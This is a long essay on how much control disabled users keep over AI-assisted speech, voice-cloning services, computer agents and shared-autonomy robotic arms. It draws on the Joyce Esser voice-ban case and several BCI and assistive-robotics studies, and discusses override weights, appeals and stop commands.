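Harrell's interface has several of these features. He can choose alternative sentences or words and type with an on-screen keyboard. He can also turn a filter for adult language on or off, whereas a company that hosts a user's voice may impose its own content rules. But the published list of selected features includes no control over how strongly the language model influences the result, so he apparently can't adjust this himself.

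Developers of such systems have raised this problem. *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* (van Stuijvenberg, Broekman and colleagues, 2024) draws on four focus groups held in 2022. One participant warned that language models could produce sentences the user did not specifically want to say, and that the models' biases could affect the output. Another raised the possibility of decoding an internal monologue. Only five of the 19 participants discussed speech BCIs, too few to show how common these worries are. The speech BCI group also wanted speed and natural conversation, which are hard to combine with more checking.

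Opinions differ on when accuracy should come before speed. *The ethics of speech ownership*, a 2024 editorial, suggests that accuracy may matter more for simple messages such as care needs, and fluency more for opinions and emotions. In their review of user control, van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest that fast, less controlled speech may be good enough for everyday tasks such as getting ready in the morning, while discussing consent to a medical procedure calls for much more control. The consequences of an error are probably a better guide than the type of message. Which shirt to wear and which drug to give are both care needs, but only a mistake about the drug is harmful.

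### Whose sentence is it?

Checking a sentence against what the user meant assumes that the user had a definite sentence in mind. Maslen and Rainey (2020) question this in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, because people often start talking with "hazy intentions". They know they want to agree or object, and find the words as they go. When a language model supplies some of those words, the user may have no finished sentence in mind to compare them with.

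This makes speech different from most assisted movement. Someone in a brain-controlled wheelchair may not care which path it takes across the room, as long as it gets there safely. In speech the wording itself often matters, so Maslen and Rainey argue that users need continuing influence over how a sentence develops. They accept that this may mean losing some of the efficiency gained from automation.

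One proposal is to treat a decoded sentence as the user's own only if the user endorses what it says. An exact transcript isn't enough, because a decoder could reproduce an intrusive thought word for word and the person might still reject it. Responsibility is a separate question, because someone who knowingly uses an unreliable decoder might bear some responsibility for the harm a sentence causes even if they don't endorse it.

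A difficulty with this test is that the software's suggestion can influence whether the user endorses it. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues describe how a user might accept a sentence that is nearly right as what they had meant all along, and even come to see it as their own view. Fatigue also makes users more likely to accept a sentence, since accepting it takes a second and repairing it can take a minute.

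Harrell's correction screen reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because language models also generate the alternatives it offers. He marked 76% of sentences as fully correct after typing a replacement word himself, compared with 65% after using the other editing options. The keyboard may not have caused the whole difference, because he may have used it for different kinds of sentence. It is still worth keeping because it lets him enter a word that no model has suggested.

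### Testing who wrote the words

Facilitated communication, in which a helper called a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing, provides a precedent for testing authorship. Many families and professionals believed that the messages came from the disabled person. In the early 1990s, researchers began to test this by using information the facilitator did not have. They might show the person an object while the facilitator was out of the room, or show the two of them different pictures, and then ask the person to type what they had seen. In controlled tests, the typed answers generally did not include what only the disabled person knew. When the pictures differed, the answers often named the one the facilitator had seen. Many facilitators had sincerely believed that they were not steering the typing.

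A sincere helper's account is poor evidence of authorship, and so is a fluent message. But the comparison with speech BCIs has limits, because a language model has no access to the picture and only predicts which words usually follow others. Harrell has also passed something close to a message-passing test. In the prompted sessions, the software had to recover sentences from his brain activity, and no language model could guess 99.2% of the words from a 125,000-word vocabulary without that activity, so there is little doubt that he is the main author of what his BCI says.

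It is still uncertain how often the language model overrides what the user meant to say. Average accuracy on ordinary sentences is a weak test of this, because the model's predictions are usually right. A stricter test would give the user unlikely private information to convey, such as an unusual name or a refusal where most people would agree. Researchers could then compare the output with and without the language model. Kunz and colleagues did something similar in their counting experiment when they removed the model's bias toward numbers in order. Researchers should also ask the user to say nothing in some trials, to see whether the system stays silent.

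The best time for such a test is before anyone relies on the BCI for a serious decision, and again after a major change to the decoder, such as Harrell's switch to a new model. Testing him in the middle of a conversation would mean treating each sentence as suspect. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues warn that listeners who know about a decoder's errors may refuse to accept what the user says even after repeated confirmation. In that case, the user's ability to veto any sentence would not help them get one believed.

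## What can a company do when it hosts a user's voice or AI agent?

Harrell's decoder and its language model run on computers in his home. Many other people who have lost their speech use a hosted service. They type on their own device, and a company's servers produce the voice or suggest the words. One company, ElevenLabs, clones a person's voice from old recordings. Over a thousand people with speech difficulties have used the cloning tool since ElevenLabs made it free for them, according to an MIT Technology Review count quoted by Human Progress.

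The operator of a hosted service can suspend a user's account, filter what the user says, change the model behind the voice or discontinue the product. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2024), which also cover the UK, allow the company to delete content and suspend access to all or part of the service. The company can also update the service as long as it still matches the description customers paid for, and a cloned voice that sounds slightly different after an update might well meet that condition. The company must tell users before making a change that would seriously disadvantage them, and they can then leave and get a refund of anything they have prepaid, though users with a free voice would have no payment to refund.

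A company's rules still apply when its software runs on the user's own device. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) covers offline and on-device use, as well as products that other companies build with its technology. But while a company that objects to something a user says can close an account on its own servers within minutes, it may have no quick way to disable a voice stored on the user's tablet.

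### The ban on Joyce Esser

Joyce Esser, who lives in the UK, has motor neurone disease, the group of diseases that includes ALS. She used recordings of her old voice to clone it with ElevenLabs. Jessica Hamzelou reported Esser's story in MIT Technology Review in early 2025, and *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025), a post on the US legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the main passages.

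Esser typed a message for the clone to read out: "Come on, Hunnie, get your arse in gear!!" She added that she had better get her knickers on too. The next day ElevenLabs warned her not to use inappropriate language again. Then it banned her. Esser said a human made that decision, so an overly strict word filter may not fully explain the ban. When she contacted the company, it apologised and reinstated her account. Hamzelou wrote that the reason for the ban was still unclear.

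Despite the ban, Esser could still communicate, and she corresponded with Hamzelou through email, speech, text-to-voice tools and a writing board. But she lost the voice that sounded like her, which she had already lost once to the disease. A person with no other working speech aid would have lost much more.

Under its July 2024 terms, which were probably in force at the time, ElevenLabs could suspend someone whose content was "reasonably likely (based on objective factors)" to break the law or the company's rules. It promised to confirm its reasons and to restore access if the user showed that the suspension was unjustified. This procedure is fair for most customers, but because the suspension comes first, a disabled user has to contest it without the voice.

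The company's current policy, dated October 2026, is somewhat more protective. Reviewers consider the purpose of the content and the surrounding circumstances, and a reviewer who did so would presumably allow a remark about getting dressed. But attempted violations also count as violations, and the policy's listed categories are not exhaustive, so a user can't be sure in advance which sentences are allowed.

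How often this happens to disabled users is unknown. Swearing is an ordinary thing to do with a recovered voice. In a first-person account in Maclean's, one user describes typing everyday phrases, film quotations and swear words into the app on the first day with an ElevenLabs clone.

### Who controls the filter?

Harrell, by contrast, controls his BCI's adult-language filter himself. Peracha and colleagues put the setting in his on-screen menu, where a care partner with the mouse could presumably change it too. He can leave the filter off and swear without losing the ability to speak through the BCI.

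Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who has a speech impairment, chose a different kind of filter for himself. He has relied for over a decade on augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), meaning aids that supplement or replace speech, and mostly types on his phone and shows people the screen. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2025) describes how he logged 19,764 of his own messages over seven months and used them to train a language model to finish his sentences. Before the training, an automatic filter removed 269 messages with potentially offensive content, though he could still type such content himself. He wanted the filter partly because the messages would go to OpenAI's servers, and partly because he didn't trust a model to swear or make dark jokes at the right moment.

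His filter restricted the software's suggestions, but ElevenLabs restricted what Esser could say by applying its rule to a finished sentence she had written herself. There is a reasonable case for cautious defaults when software proposes words, because a user may accept a suggestion in a hurry. The case is much weaker when the software only reads the user's words aloud.

Moderation can also lead users to censor themselves. Within the first two weeks of logging, Weinberg noticed that he was avoiding swear words, gossip and some of his usual jokes. He once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour because he didn't want a record of it. He did this even though he was collecting the messages for his own project and no company was threatening to cut him off. Someone who has received a warning like Esser's has more reason to hold back.

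### Chatbots that draft replies

Hosted language models are appealing because they are fast. In *It's Complicated*, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) put the speed of some text-based AAC at about 2 words a minute. At that rate a ten-word reply takes five minutes, and by then the conversation has usually moved on. A model that offers whole sentences could reduce this to a few seconds. But Frisch and colleagues warn that listeners may wrongly conclude that the AI controls the message and so take the user less seriously.

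At least one BCI company has connected a chatbot to its implant. In 2024 Synchron announced a chat feature that uses OpenAI's models to generate prompts for texting, based on context that includes the user's emotion. The feature accepts text, audio and images, NBC Los Angeles reported, and the user picks from the prompts it produces. Synchron says that it does not share users' brain data with OpenAI, but OpenAI's models presumably have to receive the conversation to suggest a reply, including the words of anyone else in the room. The announcement quotes a user with ALS called Mark, who expects the technology to help him stay in touch with loved ones as his disease progresses, but his hopes don't show how much time the feature saves or how much control it gives users.

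In *MindChat* (2025), ten people who had never used a BCI spelled messages with a system that reads the brain's response to flickering targets, while OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested text. They did significantly better in dialogue tasks with this system than with traditional BCI spellers. The system gave them 3 seconds to consider the suggestions and needed 1.5 seconds of brain signal to register a choice. The hosted model added 1 to 2 seconds, so the user spent up to about a third of each cycle waiting for it.

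Weinberg used his personal model for three months in what had become his main communication app. It learned his mixture of English and Spanish, but it occasionally suggested intimate details in conversations where they were inappropriate. He has only minor motor impairments and types on a full keyboard, so he can ignore a bad suggestion with little effort. Rejecting or editing one can take far more effort for someone who selects letters with a switch, and his study did not measure the effort of reading suggestions. The evidence on authorship is mixed. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024) tested AI tools for making jokes in time, and found that some AAC users gladly let the AI choose part of the wording for speed, while others worried about authenticity.

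Weinberg considered models small enough to run on his own device, but one, Google's Gemma 3, lost coherence after training on his messages. He chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini because its output sounded most like him, so he depends on a model he can't keep a copy of. If OpenAI withdrew it, he could train a replacement on his log of messages, but he would have to find another model that sounded like him.

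### Agents that operate a computer

An AI agent carries out tasks that take several steps, such as writing and running code or clicking through a website. Some disabled researchers already rely on this kind of help. *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (Muller, Tóth and Roberts, 2026) describes a study of speech recognition whose first author, Muller, works through an AI-assisted eye-gaze interface. He used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to write and debug code, calculate statistics and draw figures. Muller, Tóth and Roberts report that they ran all the code themselves, read every reported number in the output files and made the scientific decisions.

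*Per-Aetiology Contrastive Severity Embeddings with Phonological Pseudo-Labelling for Multilingual Dysarthric Speech* (2026) contains a similar declaration. Its first author, who has motor neurone disease and communicates only by gaze, also used Claude to help design the experiments and draft the manuscript. The declaration compares this to a blind researcher's use of a screen reader. The comparison is right about access, but a screen reader doesn't draft anything, and one installed on the researcher's own computer keeps working if an online account closes.

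Experiments on agents have mostly involved blind people. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind users an agent for three weeks and collected 1,258 commands across 12 desktop applications. The best of five models, GPT-5, completed 52.5% of them. On average, each person gave seven or eight commands a day, of which three or four failed. The agent misidentified things on the screen, planned badly, lost track of conditions the user had set or failed to recognise when to finish. Newer, stronger models would probably fail less often. Unlike these participants, many people with paralysis can see the agent going wrong but can't reach a key to stop it.

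Suppose a user with paralysis asks an agent to email a care agency and pay its invoice.

| Step | What the user can do | What the user can't take back |
|---|---|---|
| User gives the instruction | Reword or withdraw it | Nothing yet |
| Agent searches the mailbox for the invoice | Cancel the task | The agent has already read private messages |
| Agent drafts the email and fills in the payment form | Edit the text, recipient or amount | Usually nothing |
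| Agent asks for approval | Confirm or refuse | Nothing, if the user refuses |
| Agent sends the email | Recall it, if the mail service delays sending by a few seconds | After that, the email |
| Agent submits the payment | Cancel it, if the bank still has it pending | After that, the payment, unless the bank or the agency returns it |

Asking for approval at every click would defeat the purpose of the agent. Asking before the email and again before the payment would take Harrell a second or two by gaze. The request should display the actual text, recipient and amount, because an agent may describe its plan correctly even after losing track of a condition. A bank's approval screen adds protection as long as the agent can't press the button. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. The researchers developed this idea after four blind or low-vision people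 tried a web agent for a week.

Undoing an action is less dependable than approving it because undoing has a deadline. If a mail service holds a message for five seconds, Harrell has time to recall it, but with the timings in *MindChat*, a single selection would take 4.5 of those seconds.

The operator can stop the agent at any row of the table. If it suspended the account after the agent sent the email but before it made the payment, the agency would be waiting for money that never arrived. The user might not find out, because the suspension would also stop the agent from reporting the failure. Harrell's routine doesn't have this gap, because he can dictate an email, paste the text into his mail program and move the pointer to send it.

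### Why companies keep a stop

Cloned voices can seriously harm people who have never dealt with the company. Jennifer DeStefano told AARP that a caller claimed to have kidnapped her daughter and demanded a million dollars, then $50,000. She heard what sounded exactly like her daughter sobbing, but her daughter was safe. In January 2024, audio imitating Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A voice-fraud detection company traced the audio to ElevenLabs' technology, and Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported that ElevenLabs had suspended its creator's account. The Guardian (2025) reported on extremists who use voice cloning for propaganda.

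In cases like these, an operator that waited for an appeal before acting would let the harm continue. Exempting disabled people's accounts altogether would not work either, because a thief could take one over and fraudsters would have a reason to apply for the free programme.

But suspending an account harms some customers far more than others. Someone who makes audiobooks loses some work, while someone who speaks through the service loses their voice in daily family life and perhaps during a medical appointment. That user is also usually speaking in their own voice, which removes the main worry about impersonation unless someone else has got into the account.

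A company could respond to this difference by blocking only some uses of the voice. It might block new clones and downloads while it investigates, but let the user keep speaking live from a device it already recognises. A thief who had also stolen the device could still misuse the voice, so the company would need to be able to cut off all use when it had evidence of fraud, but not over a rude word in a private conversation.

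### Notice, appeal and a voice kept at home

Ordinary customer terms are a poor fit for someone who needs a voice every day. The 2024 terms provide for advance notice of technical suspensions, except in urgent cases. The price falls only after a suspension has lasted more than ten days within a thirty-day period, which is a long time to be without a voice. If a suspension lasts more than thirty days, the customer can cancel and get a refund.

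Appeals have similar problems. ElevenLabs now tells users how to appeal its actions against them, but its policy sets no deadline for a decision and doesn't commit the company to keeping the voice available until it decides. Anthropic requires people to log in with the banned account to reach its appeal form, and warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also offers an appeal, but repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email. A user who writes 2 words a minute needs 75 minutes to write a 150-word appeal, and could need longer if they normally write with the help of the suspended service.

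A quick reply from a person would help, as would a rule that live speech continues until somebody has decided the appeal. A local fallback would also help because it doesn't depend on the company and would still work if the company went out of business. The simplest is a generic synthetic voice installed on the user's device. It won't sound like the user, but it will say swear words when asked.

Users can prepare a backup that sounds closer to their own voice. ElevenLabs' terms allow them to download the audio they generate with some of its services, so they could store urgent and favourite phrases as sound files. They should also keep the original recordings. The Maclean's writer spent ten days collecting old audio, which a friend edited into a 48-minute file, and the clone was ready 48 hours after the upload. With that file saved, replacing the voice elsewhere might take a couple of days.

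The fallback has to be installed on the device before anything goes wrong, and the user has to be able to switch to it without help. If the switch is in an app that requires logging in to the suspended account, the user will have to wait for a care partner to find another way to activate the fallback.

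## Who wins when the user and the AI steer differently?

ElevenLabs overruled Joyce Esser by cutting off her voice. Software that helps steer a robotic arm can overrule its user many times a second, while the user is still steering, because the arm follows a mixture of the user's command and the software's. The weight given to each command largely determines who wins when they disagree.

### Adding two commands together

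Researchers call this arrangement shared autonomy. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, give a formula that many such systems use:

executed command = (1 − *a*) × user's command + *a* × software's command

The arbitration weight, *a*, is the software's share of the result. At 0 the user steers alone, and at 1 the software does.

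Suppose commands run from −1 (full speed left) to +1 (full speed right), and the software is steering the arm right at +1, towards the wrong cup. The user pushes left at −1. If *a* is 0.6, the combined command is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (+1) = +0.2. The user has slowed the arm to a fifth of full speed, but it is still moving towards the wrong cup.

Pushing harder can't help, because the user is already at the limit. If the user and the software have the same limit and both push at it in opposite directions, the combined command is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the software's weight and a positive result moves the arm in the software's direction. When *a* is above 0.5, the user can't reverse an arm that the software is driving at full speed. If the software commands only half speed, the user can still reverse the arm at any weight below two thirds.

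When the user and the software disagree, they usually steer in different directions but not opposite ones. If the user steers straight ahead and the software steers right, the arm moves in a direction between the two.

| Weight *a* | User full left, software full right | User straight ahead, software right, equal speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 (left at full speed) | Goes where the user points |
| 0.25 | −0.5 (left at half speed) | Veers 18° from the user's direction |
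| 0.5 | 0 (no movement) | Veers 45° |
| 0.6 | +0.2 (right) | Veers 56° |
| 0.75 | +0.5 (right) | Veers 72° |
| 1 | +1 (right at full speed) | Veers 90° |

The user therefore needs an override that bypasses the formula. It could freeze the arm or set *a* to 0 and hand the steering to the user. Freezing is probably the better first step for someone with a noisy signal, if the arm can safely stay where it is.

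In the experiment by Collier and colleagues, the arm moves only while the user is pushing the joystick, so the user can stop it by letting go. The formula sets only the direction, and the joystick sets the speed until the arm is very close to its target. In the example above, pushing fully left would therefore send this arm right at full speed instead of at a fifth of it, and the user would do best to let go.

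A joystick springs back when the user releases it, but a brain decoder has no equivalent. The user has to stop attempting the movement, and the decoder has to recognise that as rest, which it sometimes fails to do.

### How the software gets its share

Designers have to choose the weight or a rule for changing it. According to Farhadi and colleagues, too little automation leaves the user with a heavy workload, and too much can erode their sense of control. In many systems the weight rises with the software's confidence that it has identified the user's goal.

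Other systems ignore the goal. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes one that sets the weight from the contact force, the speeds of the person and the robot, and the distance to obstacles. The paper warns that such methods can make the controller work against the person because they don't represent what the person wants.

Control can pass quickly to the software, as an early example with implants shows. In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016) tested a robotic arm with two people who had tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs). A camera system recognised objects on a table and assigned each one an invisible cone, 25 cm long, with its narrow end at the object. When the user steered the hand into a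 cone, the software treated that object as the intended target and began to help.

Their equation gives the user's share as 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 11.6*D*)), where *D* is the hand's scaled distance from the ideal grasping position. They call the user's share α, so their weight runs the opposite way to the one above. At the far end of the cone, where *D* is 1, the software's share is about 1%. It passes 50% when the hand is roughly 15 cm from the grasping position, and reaches 75% halfway along the cone and 99.9% at the grasping position itself.

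A user who steered out of the cone regained full control. This was realistic near the cone's edge, but at the grasping position the user's command counted for a thousandth of the total, so steering away would hardly have moved the hand. The user could still refuse the object there, because the software waited for the user's command before closing the hand. Once the hand held something, the user had full control of where it went, but the software filtered out brief commands to let go so that a stray signal would not drop the object. The user had to keep up the command to release the object somewhere unplanned.

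Both participants transferred objects more successfully with this help, and they rated the task as easier. One also took a different test with two cubes placed 10 cm apart. The researchers told him which cube to lift but did not give the software this information, and he lifted one of the two in 92% of trials. The participants did not know which trials had assistance, which made the comparison fairer but also meant they couldn't make an informed choice to do without it.

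Software can also treat the user's resistance as a sign that it may have the wrong goal. *SAPS* (2026) mentions a method that measures how well the user's and the software's commands agree in direction. The score is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A designer could make the software lower its own weight after a run of low scores and let the user win.

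Software that yields whenever the user steers against it should work well with a joystick, where a push to the left nearly always means left. With a BCI, a command that contradicts the software may be a decoding error. Software that yields to every such command will also yield to noise, so the people with the noisiest signals will get the least help.

### The UCLA copilot

In a study published in Nature Machine Intelligence in September 2025, engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested how much help such a person might need. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes four participants, three with no motor impairment and one man paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap that recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). A decoder turned the recordings into movements of a cursor or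 a robotic arm, and an AI copilot adjusted those movements.

In the cursor task, participants had to hold the cursor on each of eight targets for half a second. The copilot improved the paralysed participant's performance in tasks like this almost fourfold, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. In the arm task, he moved four blocks to marked positions in about six and a half minutes with the copilot but could not complete the task without it.

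The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* also gives results for a simpler task with one block and one target. He succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants together succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 of 80 with it. His success rate with the copilot was 31%, the same as theirs without it. He improved a lot, but he still failed more than two thirds of the time.

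Researcher Sangjoon Lee explains in the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* that the copilot infers the goal from the decoder's current output, the user's recent commands, how the task works and information about the surroundings, such as a video feed of the arm. It did not track the user's eyes. For the arm, a vision model searched the camera image for anything matching the words "small cube" or "cross", so the possible goals came from a short list the researchers had written.

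Whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm of the centre of an available block or target, the copilot made it pick up or put down a block automatically, rather than blending its commands with the user's. The user could prevent this only by keeping the arm farther away. Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 cm apart, which left some room to pass between them, but on a crowded kitchen table a person might not be able to reach a glass without the arm picking up a nearby mug.

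The supplement describes no command for cancelling a pickup, and neither it nor UCLA's account mentions a way for participants to decline the cursor copilot's help. After each pickup or placement, the software waited five seconds before it could start another, which gave the user time to move away. Users could also pick up a misplaced block and move it again, but that wouldn't be an acceptable remedy if the object were a full cup.

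In four of the paralysed participant's seven four-block trials, the researchers used an earlier version that also used his steering direction. It once picked up the wrong block, and twice it failed to put a block down on a target he had reached. Each fault delayed him by 5 to 18 seconds.

One man's results are a small basis for judging what people with paralysis can expect, and the study screened for people with usable signals. Two other people with paraplegia tried the system for a day, but the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well enough for them to continue. According to the supplement, a different set of imagined or attempted actions might have worked for them. The man who took part had lost the use of his legs but not his arms, so the study can't show how someone with no reliable hand movement would manage the copilot's mistakes.

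### Does more automation make more mistakes?

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) compares three divisions of labour. Thirty adults without disabilities worked in 15 pairs in a simulated kitchen. Each pair used two robots to bring themselves the right food and drink within ten minutes.

Under "assisted teleoperation", participants drove the robot with their gaze and looked at an object to select it. They chose an action, such as picking it up, by imagining a movement while an EEG cap recorded their brain activity. "Shared autonomy" was the same except that they looked at a destination and the robot drove itself there. With "full automation", they only chose a meal and a drink by imagining movements, and the robot did everything else.

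| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |
| Ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Other failures | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average time to finish | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

The difference between 80% and 66.7% amounts to two pairs of people and is not statistically significant. The two settings also used different signals. Shared autonomy let people select objects by gaze, which is fairly dependable, while full automation relied on an EEG decoder that chose correctly between two options 59% of the time in offline tests, where guessing would score 50%. According to the paper, full automation with gaze selection might have done better. So the experiment can't show whether giving the user more control makes a robot more reliable.

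A run failed if it exceeded the time limit or if a robot delivered the wrong item. Full automation never exceeded the limit, so all five of its failures must have been wrong deliveries. When people had to direct every step, runs usually ended without a meal. When they made only two choices, a single misread choice could make the robot carry out a long sequence of actions correctly for the wrong meal. The robot would also retry a failed grasp on its own until it succeeded or time ran out.

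Participants could veto the decoder's choice between "pick" and "place" by clenching their jaw, but the robot then carried out the other action. They had no gesture for rejecting both. In some cases the swap would have been harmless, since the software ignored impossible orders, such as putting down an object that the robot wasn't holding. But someone who wanted the robot to do nothing while it held a pot of pasta could only choose between two actions. The paper describes no way to cancel an action once it had begun.

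Participants preferred full automation. They found it less work and easier to use, but asked for more feedback and the ability to step in. Scores for feeling in control varied with the level of automation, but no two levels differed significantly.

### What people choose for themselves

Disabled people have sometimes preferred to steer a robot themselves. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robotic arm for three weeks, either steering it themselves or letting it run fully automatically. Automation took significantly less effort, but those who steered were more satisfied on average at the end.

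The two groups may have had different motives. A volunteer fetching simulated pasta for an afternoon loses little by letting the robot do it. For people who depend on others for most physical tasks, moving the arm themselves may be part of the benefit. This is a guess, and differences between the robots could also explain the result.

In the study by Collier and colleagues, participants could set the arbitration weight themselves, from 0 to 1, by turning a dial at any moment while steering an arm towards a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The 24 participants came from a university's volunteer pool. The researchers report none of them as disabled, and warn against applying the findings directly to disabled people, whose experience of control may differ.

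Before letting participants set the weight themselves, the researchers fixed it at different levels without telling them what it was. As the weight rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less as if they were causing its movements. At some high settings, though, the paths were nearly direct and people's sense of control was still neutral or better.

Participants usually noticed when the weight differed by 0.2 between two attempts, but most judged attempts that differed by 0.1 to be the same. A system that adjusts its own weight could therefore go from 0.45 to 0.55, where the user can no longer reverse the arm, and many users might not notice until they needed to reverse it. The test compared separate attempts at grasping a can, so a change during a single movement might be easier or harder to detect. Software could avoid the problem by showing the weight on a screen, as this system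 did whenever participants had the dial.

With the dial, people chose an average weight at or near 0.5 in about 54% of 192 trials. They chose full or nearly full automation in about 20% and no assistance in about 5%. But the dial always started at 0.5, and in two thirds of trials people didn't change it during the task. Collier and colleagues suspect that turning the dial while steering was too much extra work for many people. If so, the designer who picks the starting value has more influence over the weight than the user does. The designer's influence would be even greater if the user had only one signal and had to stop steering to change the setting.

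The researchers also propose that software could detect a loss of control without asking the user, by measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement, as in the last column of the first table above. In their data, larger average angles went with a weaker sense of control. A system could lower its own weight when the angle stayed large, though with a BCI it would again have to separate disagreement from noise.

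### Dividing the decisions

The user and the software can also share a task by making different decisions, without blending their commands. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues tried this in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020) with a robotic arm that fed people pieces of fruit on a fork. Ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, used it in a laboratory. Eight more took part online by watching videos of an actor.

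After the user chose a piece of fruit, feeding involved three decisions: how to spear it, when to bring it to the mouth and at what angle to offer it. The user made all three in the low-autonomy mode, while the robot took over one in each partial mode. Participants showed no preference for the partial modes, even though these left them fewer decisions to make. The online group seemed to lean towards the least automation, especially when errors were likely to be frequent, but the differences were not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a moderate preference in either direction.

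A user might want to control when the fork approaches so that they can talk without being interrupted. When the robot controlled the timing, it approached when the user's mouth was open, because caregivers had said they looked for the same cue. People also open their mouths to talk. A caregiver can usually tell the difference, but a robot that watches only for an open mouth might bring a fork to someone mid-sentence.

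The robot also had limits that no participant could overrule. It kept to a tight safety zone around the face and stopped if it touched anything on the way there. An operator sat nearby and could also stop it. Few people would object to limits that prevent a robot from pushing a fork into their cheek, but the ethics are harder when software blocks something the user wants to do.

In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that users tend to reject highly automated robots that make more errors. They also note that most studies of gaze control recruit people without disabilities, even though disabled and non-disabled people experience the same controls differently. Larger studies with disabled users are possible. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues evaluated shared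 control of a robotic arm in 81 trials with 24 people who had limited use of their arms.

### Should the weight depend on the stakes?

A single weighting of the user's and the AI's commands is unlikely to suit both an empty cup and a full one. In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (September 2026) proposed that assistance should change with the software's uncertainty and the harm a mistake could do. The proposal is a design framework without experimental evidence, and it sets no thresholds for switching between kinds of assistance.

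It has three modes. "Fast" assistance goes ahead when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake. For example, an arm might smooth the user's path to an empty cup. "Guarded" assistance is for moderate uncertainty. If two cups stand close together, the software might show which one it has selected, limit its own movement or ask for a quick confirmation. "Slow" assistance is for high uncertainty or serious consequences, such as bringing a hot drink towards the face. The software would ask for explicit approval, do nothing or return control to the user. The choice of mode would also depend on signs of fatigue and on goals set by the user or a clinician. In systems that move things, the user could override the software at any time.

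Nagarajan worries most about assistance that adapts to the wrong measure of success. Suppose an arm's software keeps increasing its share of control because its user finishes tasks faster and objects less when it does. The scores improve while the user contributes less and less to the movement. To detect this, researchers could replay the same brain signals with different amounts of assistance, or reduce the help and measure what the user can still do. They could also count how often users override the software, though a low count could mean either that the help is good or that the override is too tiring to use.

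Some evidence suggests that people would want more control over a robot when the stakes are higher. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, participants ranked robots for various household tasks. They preferred robots that gave priority to their control significantly more strongly in high-risk situations, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies. They also kept a strong sense of agency with a robot that acted by itself if they had programmed it. This suggests that users might accept a high weight for the AI more readily if they had written the rules it follows, for example that the arm may fetch any cup but must ask before touching a knife.

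Returning control to the user when the software is uncertain, as the "slow" mode does, is safe only if the user can steer unaided. The paralysed man in the UCLA study could not complete a single paired trial without assistance, and the software would be most uncertain about weak signals like his. For a user like him, holding still or retreating to a safe position would be a better default.

Asking for approval has a similar weakness if the answer comes through the same decoder as the original command. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* provides figures for a rough calculation. Suppose a decoder picks the right one of two actions 59% of the time, and the software then reads the user's yes-or-no answer with the same accuracy. If the errors are independent, only 67% of the actions that go ahead will be right, and the user will have to start again almost half the time. The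 jaw-clench detector was 96% accurate. If a clench cancelled the action, 97% of the actions that went ahead would be right, even with the same decoder making the first choice.

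## How can someone who cannot move or speak give a stop command?

For someone who can clench their jaw, a clench can cancel a robot's mistake more reliably than an imagined movement. Stop channels, the signals that carry a stop command, also differ in speed and in whether they keep working when the equipment they are meant to stop malfunctions.

No single device suits everyone. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) compared three ways to steer a robotic arm: a joystick, a head array (switches in a headrest) and a sip-and-puff switch, which the user works by sucking or blowing on a tube. Eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people took part. One injured participant couldn't use the joystick because they had no arm control, and another couldn't use the head array because they wore a neck brace. The injured participants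 found sip-and-puff somewhat harder than the head array. The study measured how difficult the arm was to steer, which is a poor guide to how quickly someone could stop it.

### Buttons, breath, head and gaze

A button is the simplest stop for anyone who can press one. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues connected a standard accessibility button to a robotic arm that feeds people with a fork (*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*). Software checks 60 times a second that the button is connected and that nobody has pressed it. The arm halts if it receives no "all clear" message for half a second, so a loose cable or a crashed program also stops it.

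The button still has to be within reach, and at home it had to share limited space with the user's laptop and mouth joystick. He sometimes said the arm was "threading a needle" between them.

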